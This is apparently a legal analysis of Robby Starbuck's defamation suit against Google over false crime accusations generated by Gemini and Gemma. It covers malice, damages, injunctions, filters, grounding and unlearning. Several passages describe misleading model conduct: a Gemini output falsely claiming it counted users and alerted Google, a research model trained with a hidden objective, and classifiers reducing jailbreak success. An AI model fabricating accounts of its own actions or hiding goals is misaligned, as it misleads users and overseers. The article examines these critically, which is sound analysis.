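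A German court has treated AI-generated text as the company's own content, though in a case about liability, not evidence. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) describes a temporary injunction from the Regional Court of Munich over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results. The court issued the injunction because the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. It attributed them to Google because the AI rewrites and judges search results in its own words instead of just listing them. The decision shows that Starbuck needs more than attribution, because a court can hold that the words are Google's and also find that they are untrue.

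Google would reply that Gemini is neither an employee nor a spokesperson, and that no one at the company approved or adopted the confession. Google argued in its motion that reasonable readers know about "the well-known evidence of LLM hallucination", and it can consistently apply that argument to what its models generate about Google as well as about Starbuck.

Even if the outputs cleared these obstacles, a judge could exclude them if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighed their value as evidence. A first-person admission of guilt, with a call for the guilty to face consequences, sounds like testimony, so jurors might give it far more weight than the technical evidence justifies.

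In August 2025, federal rulemakers published for public comment a proposed Rule 707, which would set a stricter test for machine-generated evidence. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and a human giving the same testimony would have to qualify as an expert. The output would have to be based on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. The proposal concerns federal courts and would not bind Adams, but she could ask similar questions under the existing rules on expert evidence. Gemini's confession would probably fail the first requirement, because nobody has identified any data behind it.

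### Records that could confirm or refute the outputs

Discovery gives Starbuck a way around most of these problems. If the outputs are true, Google should have records that prove the same facts without relying on Gemini:

| Claim in the output | What to ask Google for | What would support Starbuck |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini could count its users | Its tools and standing instructions on September 9, 2025 | A working connection to usage logs |
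| It had misinformed 2,843,917 people | Logs of answers about Starbuck | False accusations sent to millions of accounts |
| It had alerted Google | Any reporting tool and the messages sent through it | A message about Starbuck from before the output |
| Google engineered a bias | Training examples, instructions to human raters, and filters | Material that encouraged false claims about conservatives |
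| Google wanted to silence a critic | Emails and chats among the people responsible | A discussion linking the model's design to his politics |

The list of tools Gemini could use is the easiest place to start. If Gemini had no access to usage logs and no way to report problems, the user count had no basis and the claim about alerting Google was false. A jury would then have little reason to trust the bias output from the same day.

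Starbuck could still prove publication even if the user count turned out to be invented. Logs showing that Gemini had sent one of the 22 statements to a few hundred strangers would be better evidence than an unexplained figure in the millions.

A built-in bias would be harder to find, but experts could do it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

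Starbuck has so far been in the same position as the fourth team. Google would resist handing over Gemini's weights and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets, so a court might limit access to independent experts under a confidentiality order. According to PPC Land, Google cited an independent study in October 2025 as showing that it had "the least biased LLM". That study would not replace access to the model, because a model can score well on average across many political topics and still treat one person unfairly.

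## Did Google knowingly or recklessly let false statements out?

The public record does not settle this. Starbuck alleges that he warned Google twice on X, once by email through an employee, and twice through his lawyers before its models generated the first of the 22 statements. Judge Adams held that these and other allegations entitle Starbuck to investigate what people at Google knew. To win, he must prove that someone responsible for the outputs knew they were false, or strongly suspected it, and let them continue. Much may depend on his lawyers' letters, which neither side gave to Adams.

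### What actual malice requires

Under *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, Starbuck must prove that Google knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. A speaker is reckless only if highly aware that the statement is probably false. A reporter who honestly believes a rumor and prints it without checking is negligent rather than reckless.

In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a jury could treat purposeful avoidance of the truth as actual malice. The plaintiff had offered audiotapes that supported his side to a newspaper, but nobody there listened to them.

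Defendants rarely admit that they doubted a statement, so plaintiffs usually rely on circumstantial evidence. Adams lists several kinds that courts have accepted, such as evidence that the defendant invented the story, had a motive to harm the plaintiff, or suspected an error and refused to acknowledge it. The story may also be so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it. A refusal to retract can count too. At trial, the evidence as a whole must be clear and convincing.

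If the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must also show that the people responsible for the publication acted with malice, or, as lawyers put it, that malice is "brought home" to them. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule in *Page v. Oath Inc.* (2022). Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had sued the owner of Yahoo News and HuffPost over eleven articles about his alleged contacts with Russian officials. He alleged malice by Michael Isikoff, who wrote the main article, and by the company's former chief executive, a supporter of Hillary Clinton. The court upheld the dismissal of his suit, mainly because Isikoff's article was at least substantially true, but also because other people had written the other ten articles and Page had not adequately alleged that they acted with malice.

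The rule comes from *Sullivan*, in which the New York Times had printed an advertisement with errors that its own earlier stories contradicted. The Supreme Court held that having those stories in the newspaper's files did not prove that the people responsible for the advertisement knew it was false. Google could make the same argument about a letter in its legal department's files.

### Whose knowledge counts when a model writes the text

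*Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a commentary published by Bloomberg Government, points out that nobody at Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and that an algorithm can't form the kind of intent at issue in defamation law. Lawyers have proposed different ways to deal with this.

Eugene Volokh, in *Large Libel Models*, tentatively argued that an AI company may act with actual malice if it receives notice of a particular false claim and refuses to act. A blog version of the article, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, gives the example of a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot had invented quotations and a federal prosecution. While designing the model, the company is very unlikely to know that the model will defame R.R. in particular. But once he complains,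 an employee can search for the quotations and find that they don't exist. Volokh compares a company that still does nothing to the newspaper that ignored the tapes.

He would not require a company to investigate every real dispute, such as when the chatbot accurately repeats a credible source's accusation and the accused person denies it. He also thinks that taking reasonable steps to block a known falsehood should protect the company, even if some versions still get through.

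A warning matters more here than it would in a suit against a newspaper, because a model writes a new answer for each user. Google can receive a complaint about one answer before the model gives the next, whereas a letter that arrives after a story runs can't change what the editor knew at publication.

A plaintiff could also argue that a company was reckless in how it designed, trained or released its model, but this is a hard argument for a public figure to use. Every developer knows that its models sometimes produce falsehoods, but that does not make any particular answer probably false. If a model invents an accusation in 1% of its answers about people, the company can reasonably expect the next answer not to contain one. Starbuck would have a stronger design argument if Google's own tests had shown that Gemma usually invented accusations when asked about named people, and Google had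 released it anyway. According to a review of Volokh's article by the online legal journal Jotwell, some private individuals might win by proving negligent design, even if nobody had warned the company about the specific falsehood.

One could also conclude that there was no malice, because no human knew about the output. Volokh told the Columbia Journalism Review that a plaintiff can sometimes prove a human writer knew a statement was false, but a machine creates a chatbot's text. If the analysis stopped there, public figures could never win, however often they complained. Volokh answers that a bookstore's staff did not write its books, but the store can be liable for selling one after learning that it contains a specific libel. The comparison is imperfect because a bookseller can remove the book, whereas a model can produce the same accusation in new words.

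Most of this disagreement is about how specific the company's knowledge must be. Starbuck alleges that Google knew its models kept generating serious false accusations about him, which is more specific than knowing that models hallucinate but less specific than knowing about one particular false claim. A warning about a false rape allegation would not have let Google predict that a model would later generate a false story about a shooting over a parking space, but it would have given Google good reason to distrust anything its models generated about Starbuck and crime. Adams did not have to decide whether that is enough.

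### The warnings Starbuck says he gave

The complaint gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened | Who at Google was involved |
|---|---|---|
| December 13, 2023 | Starbuck posted on X about Bard's false statements and asked Google to correct them | He tagged two company accounts, chief executive Sundar Pichai and chief scientist Jeff Dean |
| December 13, 2023 | A Google employee contacted him, and he emailed her about the problem | Carla Sonnenberg, an early tester of Bard |
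| February 22, 2024 | He posted again and asked whether Google would apologize publicly | He tagged Google, Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Bard |
| February 24, 2024 | Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned the day before | Sonnenberg |
| July 31, 2025 | Starbuck's lawyers sent the first legal notice | The legal department |
| August 12, 2025 | They sent the second legal notice | The legal department |
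| August 14, 2025 | Gemma generated the first five of the 22 statements | None known |

Tagging executives on X does not show that they read the posts, since the heads of large companies receive far more messages than they can read. Starbuck has stronger evidence about Krawczyk, who began following him on X after the second post. That suggests Krawczyk had noticed Starbuck, but not that he had checked the claims about Bard or believed Bard's statements were false.

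Sonnenberg could be more useful. She told Starbuck that she knew two engineers "directly involved with Bard and Gemini". If she passed his email on to them, it may have reached people who could do something about the problem. Her last message, "Sorry I couldn't help you with this, Robby. I tried", suggests that she spoke to someone, but in it she doesn't say whom, or that she resigned over his case. In the introduction to the complaint, Starbuck's lawyers refer to "direct emails with Google engineers", but their detailed account describes only the correspondence with Sonnenberg, and they never call her an engineer.

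These early warnings concerned the invented links to Richard Spencer and the arguments for executing Starbuck. None of the 22 statements repeats those claims. A Google spokesperson said in ABA Journal that the company addressed the Bard hallucinations in 2023. That remark could help Starbuck because it suggests that people at Google knew about the problem, but it could also help Google because it suggests that they tried to fix it, which counts against recklessness. Starbuck says they took no corrective action.

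Starbuck describes no dated warning for the next 17 months. His lawyers then sent the two notices, at least one of them through Google's registered agent, which officially receives legal papers for the company. Google's legal support team confirmed receipt. Starbuck also alleges that Google's "human executives and legal counsel" had actual knowledge of the false statements. The facts he offers show that Google received complaints, but they don't yet show what anyone there concluded from them.

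### Two ways to read the dates

In Starbuck's view, Google ignored a clear warning. It received the first letter two weeks before August 14, and the false statements continued until October 17, 66 days after the second letter. A company that took the letters seriously would have had time to investigate at least the later statements.

The dates also fit someone gathering evidence for a lawsuit. Five of the statements date from August 14 alone, and 15 of the 22 appeared within nine days of the second letter. A burst of questioning could produce that pattern without a sudden change in the model.

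Starbuck's account is consistent with both explanations. He told Fox Business that his lawyer had sent several cease-and-desist letters, and that the accusation of child rape then convinced him to "just go forward with the lawsuit". He seems to have complained, seen the problem get worse, and sued. But he presents the child rape accusation, the most serious of the 22, as a later escalation, which suggests that the letters may not have mentioned it.

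Both explanations could be true, because Google's knowledge does not depend on who entered the prompts. The testing matters because Starbuck has to prove malice and publication for the same statement. If only his own side received the August outputs, he could not recover for them, whatever Google knew at the time. He needs at least one false statement that reached an outsider after the responsible people at Google knew enough to establish malice.

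Two days is also a short time for a large company to read a letter, check its claims and change a product. Volokh would expect a company to act "fairly promptly". The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes holding a company liable only if it fails to act within a reasonable time after receiving a notice that identifies the exact prompt and output and explains why the claim is false. The proposal is not Delaware law, but Google's lawyers could make a similar argument about what counts as fair warning.

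The seven statements from August 26 onward are probably Starbuck's best evidence of recklessness. They appeared two to nine weeks after the second letter, and at least six came from Gemini, which Google runs on its own servers and can update.

### Google's objections and the judge's answers

Google's most serious objection was that Starbuck had not disclosed the contents of the legal notices. Adams replied that Google had not attached them to its motion either, yet wanted her to assume the contents were as bad as possible for Starbuck. The *Page* court had noted that judges may sometimes consider documents that a complaint refers to, so Google could at least have tried to submit the notices, which would have helped its case if they were vague.

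Adams thought it possible that the letters identified "the same 22 representations" as the complaint. The letters could not have identified those 22 outputs, because none of them existed yet. At most, they could have described earlier outputs with the same accusations, which is plausible for the January 6 claims but less so for the shooting. The complaint describes no dated output from the preceding year and a half, so it offers little help in guessing what the lawyers were complaining about.

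Google also objected that the notices went to its lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for its models. Adams knew of no binding decision that required Starbuck to notify the engineers directly. She was not convinced that the legal department played no part in policing the models' outputs, especially since managing an AI product "is certainly a team effort". Few courts have considered how the brought-home rule applies when an AI model produced the allegedly defamatory statements.

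*Page* makes this part of her ruling more debatable than it first appears. In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule to a motion to dismiss and wrote that public figures must plead actual malice as well as prove it. Starbuck did not identify anyone who was responsible for the 22 statements and knew they were false. But the plaintiff in *Page* could get the names he needed from the articles' bylines. Starbuck can't tell from outside Google who oversees Gemini's answers about public figures, and Delaware's rules let him allege malice in general terms.

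Google argued that the X posts concerned Bard, not the models that produced the statements in the suit. Adams answered that Google had combined Bard with Gemini, so the two might share what she called a "defamatory design". She claimed only that no binding decision required her to ignore the posts, not that they were strong evidence. The merger of the two names is weak evidence that the underlying models had the same flaw, and Gemma, which produced most of the statements, is a separate family of models. A better reason to consider the posts is that malice depends on the state of mind of people at Google, not on its software. An executive who learned in 2023 that Google's chatbot was inventing stories about Starbuck could still have remembered it in 2025.

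Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no decision requiring a plaintiff to explain this in a complaint. Starbuck will need an answer later, because it is hard to show that employees recklessly let the statements continue if they had no practical way to stop them.

In its reply brief, Google argued that the notices from Starbuck's lawyers could not show malice in the statements seen by the two people who approached him in person, because they might have seen the falsehoods before the notices were sent, or seen different ones. Adams again thought it possible that they had seen the same falsehoods after the notices. Dates established in discovery could make Google's objection much stronger, particularly for the woman from the mothers' group, who may have spoken with Starbuck before July 31.

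Adams raised a point that neither side had discussed, which is that courts have treated invented sources as evidence of malice, and Starbuck alleges many of them. The comparison is weak because a reporter who makes up a source knows it is false, while no one at Google necessarily knows when its model makes one up. The invented articles are useful evidence of malice only if someone at Google learned of them and let the model keep citing them.

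### Why *Walters* did not control the outcome

Google argued that its accuracy warnings ruled out malice, and again relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mark Walters had claimed that OpenAI acted with malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. Judge Cason rejected this, writing that there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" the output about him would probably be false. In her view, malice required that knowledge. Calvert, who quotes her in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), explains that a company must be aware that the specific output is probably false, not just that its product makes mistakes.

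As with publication, Adams distinguished the case partly because Cason had ruled after discovery. She also found that Starbuck was making different arguments. He alleges, based largely on Gemini's own output, that Google deliberately engineered its models to defame him. Google cited no decision on whether a general disclaimer defeats a claim of intentional falsehood. Starbuck also says he warned Google before the outputs appeared, whereas Walters had sued without asking OpenAI for a correction.

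The prior warning is the more convincing difference because it addresses the gap that Cason identified, though it may not close it completely. If a Delaware court adopted her focus on the specific output, Google could argue that nobody can know an answer is false before the model has written it. Taken literally, that argument would protect a company that had received a hundred complaints about the same invented crime. A court could avoid that result by asking whether employees knew the accusation was false, rather than whether they foresaw the exact words.

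*Walters* still shows what Google's defense may look like after discovery. Goldman reads Cason as implying that a company's efforts to reduce hallucinations automatically rule out actual malice. That would go too far if the efforts were general and the warning was about one person, since the company could still have ignored the warning. But if Google presents an expert on those efforts, Starbuck will need his own.

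### What discovery would have to show

Adams described one scenario that would support Starbuck. In it, the letters identify the false statements and reach the people responsible for policing the outputs. Those people could act, but they do nothing while the models continue to produce the statements.

Starbuck's lawyers already have copies of the letters, so the first part should be easy to settle. The rest depends on what happened inside Google. They will want to know who opened the letters, who forwarded them, whether anyone checked the accusations, and who had the authority to change Gemini or withdraw Gemma. The answers could lead to very different results:

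| What Google's records show | Likely effect on the malice claim |
|---|---|
| The product team read the letters, accepted that the claims were false and chose to do nothing | Strong evidence of malice |
| The team tried to fix the problem, but the model produced new versions | Evidence of good faith |
| The letters sat unread in a queue | Probably negligence, which is not enough |
| Managers arranged not to see such complaints | Possible malice, as in *Harte-Hanks* |
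| Lawyers knew, but nobody told the product team | Depends on whether the lawyers were responsible for the outputs |

Google's spokesperson said in October 2025 that the company had tried to work with Starbuck's lawyers. If so, someone at Google dealt with the complaints before he sued, which conflicts with his allegation that Google "sat back and did nothing", but also means his lawyers could question that person.

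Attorney-client privilege will make this harder, because Google can usually withhold its lawyers' legal advice about the letters, and that may include some of the most revealing messages. But the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Google would normally have to list the messages it withholds, with their dates, senders and recipients, and that list could show whether the warning left the legal department. If Google defended itself by saying its lawyers had investigated in good faith, it might have to disclose what they found.

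Internal messages can greatly strengthen a case like this. In the voting machine company Dominion's Delaware suit against Fox News, discovery turned up messages in which Fox hosts and executives doubted the election fraud claims the network was airing. In 2023, the judge left actual malice for a jury to decide, and Fox settled before the trial began. Starbuck does not have comparable evidence against Google so far.

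Starbuck can point to Google's response to Senator Blackburn as evidence of what it could have done. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio the night after she complained, though his lawyers had been writing to the company since July. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove fault, but they may allow it as proof that a fix was feasible if the defendant denies that. The removal was only a partial fix, but it suggests that Google could act within days on at least one of the products once the right people decided to.

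## What harm must Starbuck show, and what could a court order?

Starbuck must show that the false statements harmed him, and how much proof he needs depends on which state's law applies. Delaware lets a jury presume some harm from an accusation as serious as child rape, while Tennessee requires evidence of harm. Judge Adams did not decide which law applies, because she found that the emotional distress he alleges is enough under either. Starbuck also wants an order that Google's AI never repeat the accusations. A Delaware court is unlikely to consider such an order until the accusations have been found false, and Google has no way to guarantee compliance.

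### Why the judge did not choose a state

Google's main authority on Tennessee law was *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols*, a 1978 opinion by Justice Brock. A Memphis newspaper had reported that a woman shot Ruth Nichols after finding her own husband at Nichols's home. The article left out that Nichols's husband and two neighbors were there too, so it implied an affair.

Brock held that a plaintiff must "plead and prove injury" even when the defamatory meaning is obvious. Nichols had such evidence: she testified that friends had turned against her, her family had to move, and she had changed her telephone number four times because of harassing calls. Google said Starbuck's complaint contained nothing comparable about his reputation and too little about his distress.

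A Delaware court chooses between two states' laws only if the choice would change the result. Adams therefore asked whether the facts alleged in the complaint would survive dismissal in Tennessee, regardless of the "per se" label. She relied on *West v. Media General Convergence*, in which the Tennessee Supreme Court (2001) wrote that a plaintiff does not have to prove out-of-pocket losses, because evidence of humiliation or emotional distress is enough.

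The court in *West* was deciding whether Tennessee recognizes a different claim, false light invasion of privacy, so its sentence is not a ruling on a defamation suit. But the sentence is consistent with older law. Brock himself quoted *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), in which the US Supreme Court counted mental anguish as an actual injury. He also cited a 1976 case in which that court allowed damages for anguish after the plaintiff had dropped her claim for harm to her reputation. Adams added a 2025 Tennessee appeals decision that struck out damages for harm to reputation without dismissing the claim.

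Starbuck alleges that he now regularly wonders whether strangers believe he is a monster and will attack him, his wife or his children. He says the assassination of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk on September 10, 2025, has worsened these fears. Police arrested someone in the past year for threatening to kill Starbuck, and the FBI is investigating other death threats. Adams found this specific enough for the case to proceed.

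### What would change if Tennessee law applied

The choice of state law could matter a great deal at trial. A Delaware judge would apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. When a statement reaches people in many states, that is usually the state where the plaintiff lives, so Google has a good argument for applying Tennessee law.

*Gertz* would not stop a Delaware jury from presuming harm to Starbuck's reputation. It restricts presumed damages only when a plaintiff has not proved actual malice, and Starbuck must prove actual malice to win.

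In Tennessee, Starbuck could argue that Brock adopted the stricter rule because of *Gertz*, in a private citizen's case, and that the rule should not bind a plaintiff who has proved malice. One sentence near the end of Brock's opinion can be read that way, though the rule contains no such exception. Punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff, are also at risk. In *Emerson v. Garner* (1987), a Tennessee appeals court upheld a ruling that a punitive award cannot stand without an award of actual damages.

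A Tennessee statute also generally caps damages for noneconomic harm, including emotional distress and injury to reputation, at $750,000. If the cap applied, Starbuck could recover the $15 million he wants in compensation only by proving at least $14.25 million in financial losses. The distress that kept his complaint from being dismissed could then bring him only a small part of what he is asking for.

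### What he has to support the $15 million

Starbuck's $15 million figure is an estimate with no calculation behind it so far. His complaint lists several kinds of injury but gives details of only some:

| Injury alleged | Details in the complaint | Evidence that would help at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional distress | Fear of violence against him and his family | Testimony from him, relatives or a doctor |
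| Reputation | Two strangers raised false accusations with him | People who thought less of him or avoided him |
| Career and income | No lost job, contract or sponsor named | Canceled deals, emails, a drop in earnings |
| Cost of countering the statements | No amounts or services named | Invoices |

Starbuck will find it difficult to prove causation even for his distress. He acknowledges that he faces "grave, credible threats of violence" because of his activism, "[e]ven without Google's defamation". Google can therefore attribute much of his fear to threats that had nothing to do with its models. He also blames his distress on Bard's arguments for executing him, which are not among the 22 statements. A threat that mentioned one of those statements would be much stronger evidence, but he does not describe one.

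The distress also has to come from publication. Defamation law compensates for what a statement did once it reached other people, not for the upset of reading in private that an AI has called you a rapist. Starbuck ties his fears to publication by asking how many of the people he meets have read the outputs, and he will need to show that some had. Mark Walters lost partly because he admitted that ChatGPT's output had not harmed him, an admission Starbuck has not made.

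Judges may also object to a damages request that is out of proportion to the harm. In *Organovo Holdings, Inc. v. Dimitrov*, Laster (2017), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, described "choking" on a biotechnology company's request for about $174 million in general damages from a man who had criticized it online. The company cut the request to about $38 million, and Laster dismissed the case on other grounds.

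### An order against repeating the accusations

An award of money would not prevent further false answers, so Starbuck is asking for a permanent injunction requiring Google to "ensure that Google AI does not republish" any statements about him that the court has found defamatory. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys can be held in contempt.

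Adams cannot simply add an injunction to a verdict, because Delaware still follows the old English division of trial courts. The Superior Court hears claims for damages, with juries, while the Court of Chancery has no juries and grants remedies such as injunctions. Starbuck concedes this in a footnote to his complaint and says he will ask to move the case to Chancery after a finding of falsity. Alternatively, the state's chief justice could designate Adams to sit as a Chancery judge, so she could handle both stages.

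Courts have long been reluctant to issue such orders. Laster traces the rule that "equity will not enjoin a libel" to eighteenth-century England, where Parliament had fought to have juries rather than judges decide which publications were defamatory. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court gave the resistance to prior restraints (orders that forbid speech in advance) a constitutional basis. A jury examines a statement before damages are awarded for it, but an injunction issued too early could suppress a true one.

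In recent decades, several American courts have accepted a narrow exception that lets a judge forbid a defendant to repeat particular statements after a final finding that they are false. Laster counted five state supreme courts in favor. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2014 that its state constitution does not allow even these limited orders. Laster knew of no Delaware case on the question and left it open.

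Later Delaware decisions are more encouraging for Starbuck. In *Perlman v. Vox Media, Inc* (2019), the Delaware Court of Chancery said that a jury first decides whether the defendant is liable for defamation, and the plaintiff may then seek an injunction only if the defendant does not remove the material after the verdict. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed and adopted that court's reasons in *Perlman v. Vox Media* (2021). But the Chancery judge had ruled against the plaintiffs for lack of jurisdiction, so the case did not test an actual injunction. In another case after *Organovo*, the Court of Chancery refused to restrain speech in advance even though it considered the claims "colorable", or to have some apparent merit.

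The *Perlman* sequence suits a website better than a chatbot. Vox could delete an article, and anyone could check that it was gone. Google has no stored article about Starbuck to delete, and a week of correct answers would not prove that the next answer would be correct.

Starbuck would also have to show that the accusations are likely to recur. In *Organovo*, Laster found no reason to expect further statements from the defendant, who had taken down his reports and posts. Google could point to Gemini's answer to Fox's reporters the day after the suit began, which identified the accusations as AI inventions. Starbuck would need recent outputs from the products in use at the time of trial.

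If an order covered only the exact sentences in the 22 outputs, a model could change the location of the shooting from a parking lot to a bar without violating it. An order against any false statement about Starbuck would be too broad. Laster had once signed a default order barring a company from "making any further defamatory statements" about Organovo, and he later called its breadth "constitutionally suspect at best". A workable order would describe the substance of the accusations, such as that Starbuck has a criminal conviction or was at the Capitol on January 6, and let Google show that a statement had since become true. The company in *Organovo* had proposed a similar safeguard.

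The word "ensure" is also a problem, because Google can make the result likely but not certain. A judge could instead order specific steps that Google could carry out and a court could check, such as running a filter, testing each new model with an agreed set of questions, and answering reports within a few days.

### Filters on a name or an accusation

The crudest method is to stop a chatbot from writing the person's name. Meta did something close to this after Starbuck's first complaint. In late 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off in the middle of answers containing certain names, including those of Jonathan Turley, a law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had previously falsely accused both men.

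A name filter works well against exact matches and costs almost nothing to run, but it blocks legitimate uses of the name too. ChatGPT also would not output "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake, and the block applied to every David Mayer until OpenAI lifted it. A court order requiring a filter on "Robby Starbuck" would suppress a great deal of true speech to prevent a few false statements, because users could not ask about his campaigns, his films or this lawsuit. The filter would also miss "Robbie Starbuck", the spelling in the invented Wall Street Journal headline.

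A more precise filter uses a second model to read each answer and block it if it accuses Starbuck of one of the listed crimes, which can catch new wording. The best evidence on such filters comes from Anthropic's January 2025 test of classifiers meant to stop its model from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points but required about 24% more computing.

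Suppose a filter worked equally well here and blocked about 95% of false accusations. If the model would have given false accusations to 200 of 10,000 people without the filter, about 10 people would still get one with it. Despite this large improvement, Google would still violate an order to "ensure" that the model never makes false accusations.

The filter would also have to distinguish an accusation from a report about one. The sentence "Google's AI falsely accused Starbuck of assault" contains nearly the same words as the accusation itself. If the filter blocked both, people who had already heard the accusation could not learn from the chatbot that it was untrue.

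### Search results and refusals

Starbuck alleges that competing chatbots consult credible public sources before answering and that Google's fell below this standard. Connecting a model to a search engine, which developers call grounding, should help with someone who has been in the news as often as he has, but each search takes extra computation and time.

But grounded answers still contain many errors. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists checked about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Gemini did worst, at 76%, mostly because of poor sourcing. Many of these problems were missing or misleading citations rather than invented facts, so the figures do not measure how often the assistants defame people.

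A closer example is James Keene's suit against Google over AI Overviews, its search summaries. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that a May 2025 summary described him as serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not include this. He alleges that another summary, in June 2026, repeated the claim of a life sentence and placed him in Butner, North Carolina.

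The television series *Black Bird* tells how Keene befriended Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in prison. Hall is the one serving a life sentence, at a prison in Butner. The summaries seem to have attributed Hall's sentence to Keene because the same pages discuss both men. The model apparently mixed up the two men even though search gave it accurate documents. If Keene's dates are right, the error recurred more than a year after it first appeared.

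Google could instead train its models to decline to answer when they are unsure. OpenAI published figures on this trade-off in September 2025, using a test of short factual questions. Its older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The newer model's share of correct answers was only slightly lower, at 22% compared with 24%.

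That trade-off is good for someone in Starbuck's position, since "I don't know of any accusations" harms nobody. It is less attractive to a company whose users want answers, and 26% is still a high error rate, though the questions were chosen to be hard. Google could use the strictest setting only for questions about crimes and sexual misconduct by named people, but its AI would then refuse more questions about politicians and executives whose crimes are real and well documented.

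### Retraining and removing knowledge

Further training can teach a model the right answers to a set of questions about Starbuck, but it is less reliable for questions outside that set. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues, several of them at Google, found that a model learned new facts slowly this way and became more likely to hallucinate about other things as it learned them. Retraining a large model from scratch would be far more expensive, and would not address the cause if the model was inventing the accusations rather than copying them from its training text.

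For the same reason, "unlearning", a group of methods for removing particular knowledge from a trained model, fits this case poorly. It suits a model that has memorized something, such as a home address or a copyrighted book. Gemma's problem was probably that it had too little information about Starbuck, and deleting facts could leave it with even less. Making the model stop recognizing his name might work better, because it could then treat it as unfamiliar and decline to answer, but the model would also lose the accurate information it has about him.

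The removal may not last, either. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods. After unlearning with methods designed to keep the model useful, the model retained on average 21% of what it was supposed to have forgotten. That share rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the model by storing its numerical settings less precisely, which people routinely do to run models on cheaper computers. The methods had changed the settings so slightly that rounding undid much of the change.

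The most promising approach for Gemini is to combine these methods. It would search for facts, decline to answer when the search finds no support for an accusation, and check the answer with a filter before the user sees it. Google runs Gemini on its own servers, so it could add them all without anyone having to install anything.

### Why Google cannot recall Gemma

None of that affects a downloaded copy of Gemma, which is a file of numbers on someone else's computer and can run without an internet connection. Google can stop distributing the file and release a corrected version, but it cannot make people delete the old version or switch to the new one. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Blackburn's complaint, but this did not change the downloaded copies.

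Google also cannot count on safeguards it ships with the model. A filter that runs alongside Gemma is separate software, and anyone who has the model can leave it out. Developers can train their copies further and share the modified versions under other names, and those versions may keep the original errors. An unmodified copy will keep making the same kinds of mistakes for as long as someone uses it.

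A court order would have similar limits. Starbuck is asking for an injunction that covers Google, its staff and anyone "acting in concert or participation with it". A developer who independently downloaded Gemma months before the order would probably not be covered. The injunction would therefore protect him least against Gemma, which produced most of the 22 statements, except where people still use it through Google's own services.

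## Is Google legally responsible for what its AI writes?

Google probably can be sued for accusations that its models invent. Section 230, the legal shield for online services, does not seem to cover text that a company's own software writes. But few judges have ruled on this question, and Adams did not have to. Google assumed for its motion that an AI output "can be defamatory", and she recorded no Section 230 argument. Google could still raise a Section 230 or First Amendment defense in its answer to the complaint.

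Companies have usually raised Section 230 early, to end a suit before discovery. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made that harder in the western states by ruling that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology policy blog, objected that the law's main benefit had been getting bogus cases thrown out as early as possible. The ruling does not bind Delaware's courts.

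### What Section 230 protects

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The law defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information.

Suppose a stranger falsely claims in a video on YouTube, which Google owns, that Starbuck shot a man. The stranger provided the information, so Starbuck could sue the stranger but not Google. If Google's staff had written part of the accusation, Google would be a content provider too, and Section 230 would not protect it from liability for that part.

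Most services influence what their users post in some way, so courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the website made users disclose legally protected characteristics through a drop-down menu before they could use it (Baughman, 2026, *Defamation by chatbot*). The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped create discriminatory content and so lost its protection. Baughman is Starbuck's lawyer, but her account of that case is not controversial.

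Google's best argument from the text of Section 230 may rest on a different definition. The law covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which sounds a little like what a chatbot does when it summarizes a page. But this definition only determines which companies can claim protection, and they must still show that the information came from someone else.

The US Supreme Court has not ruled on legal responsibility for AI output. At the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 may not cover AI output, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. His remark is not binding, but it may encourage other judges to read the law the same way.

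### When a model invents a crime

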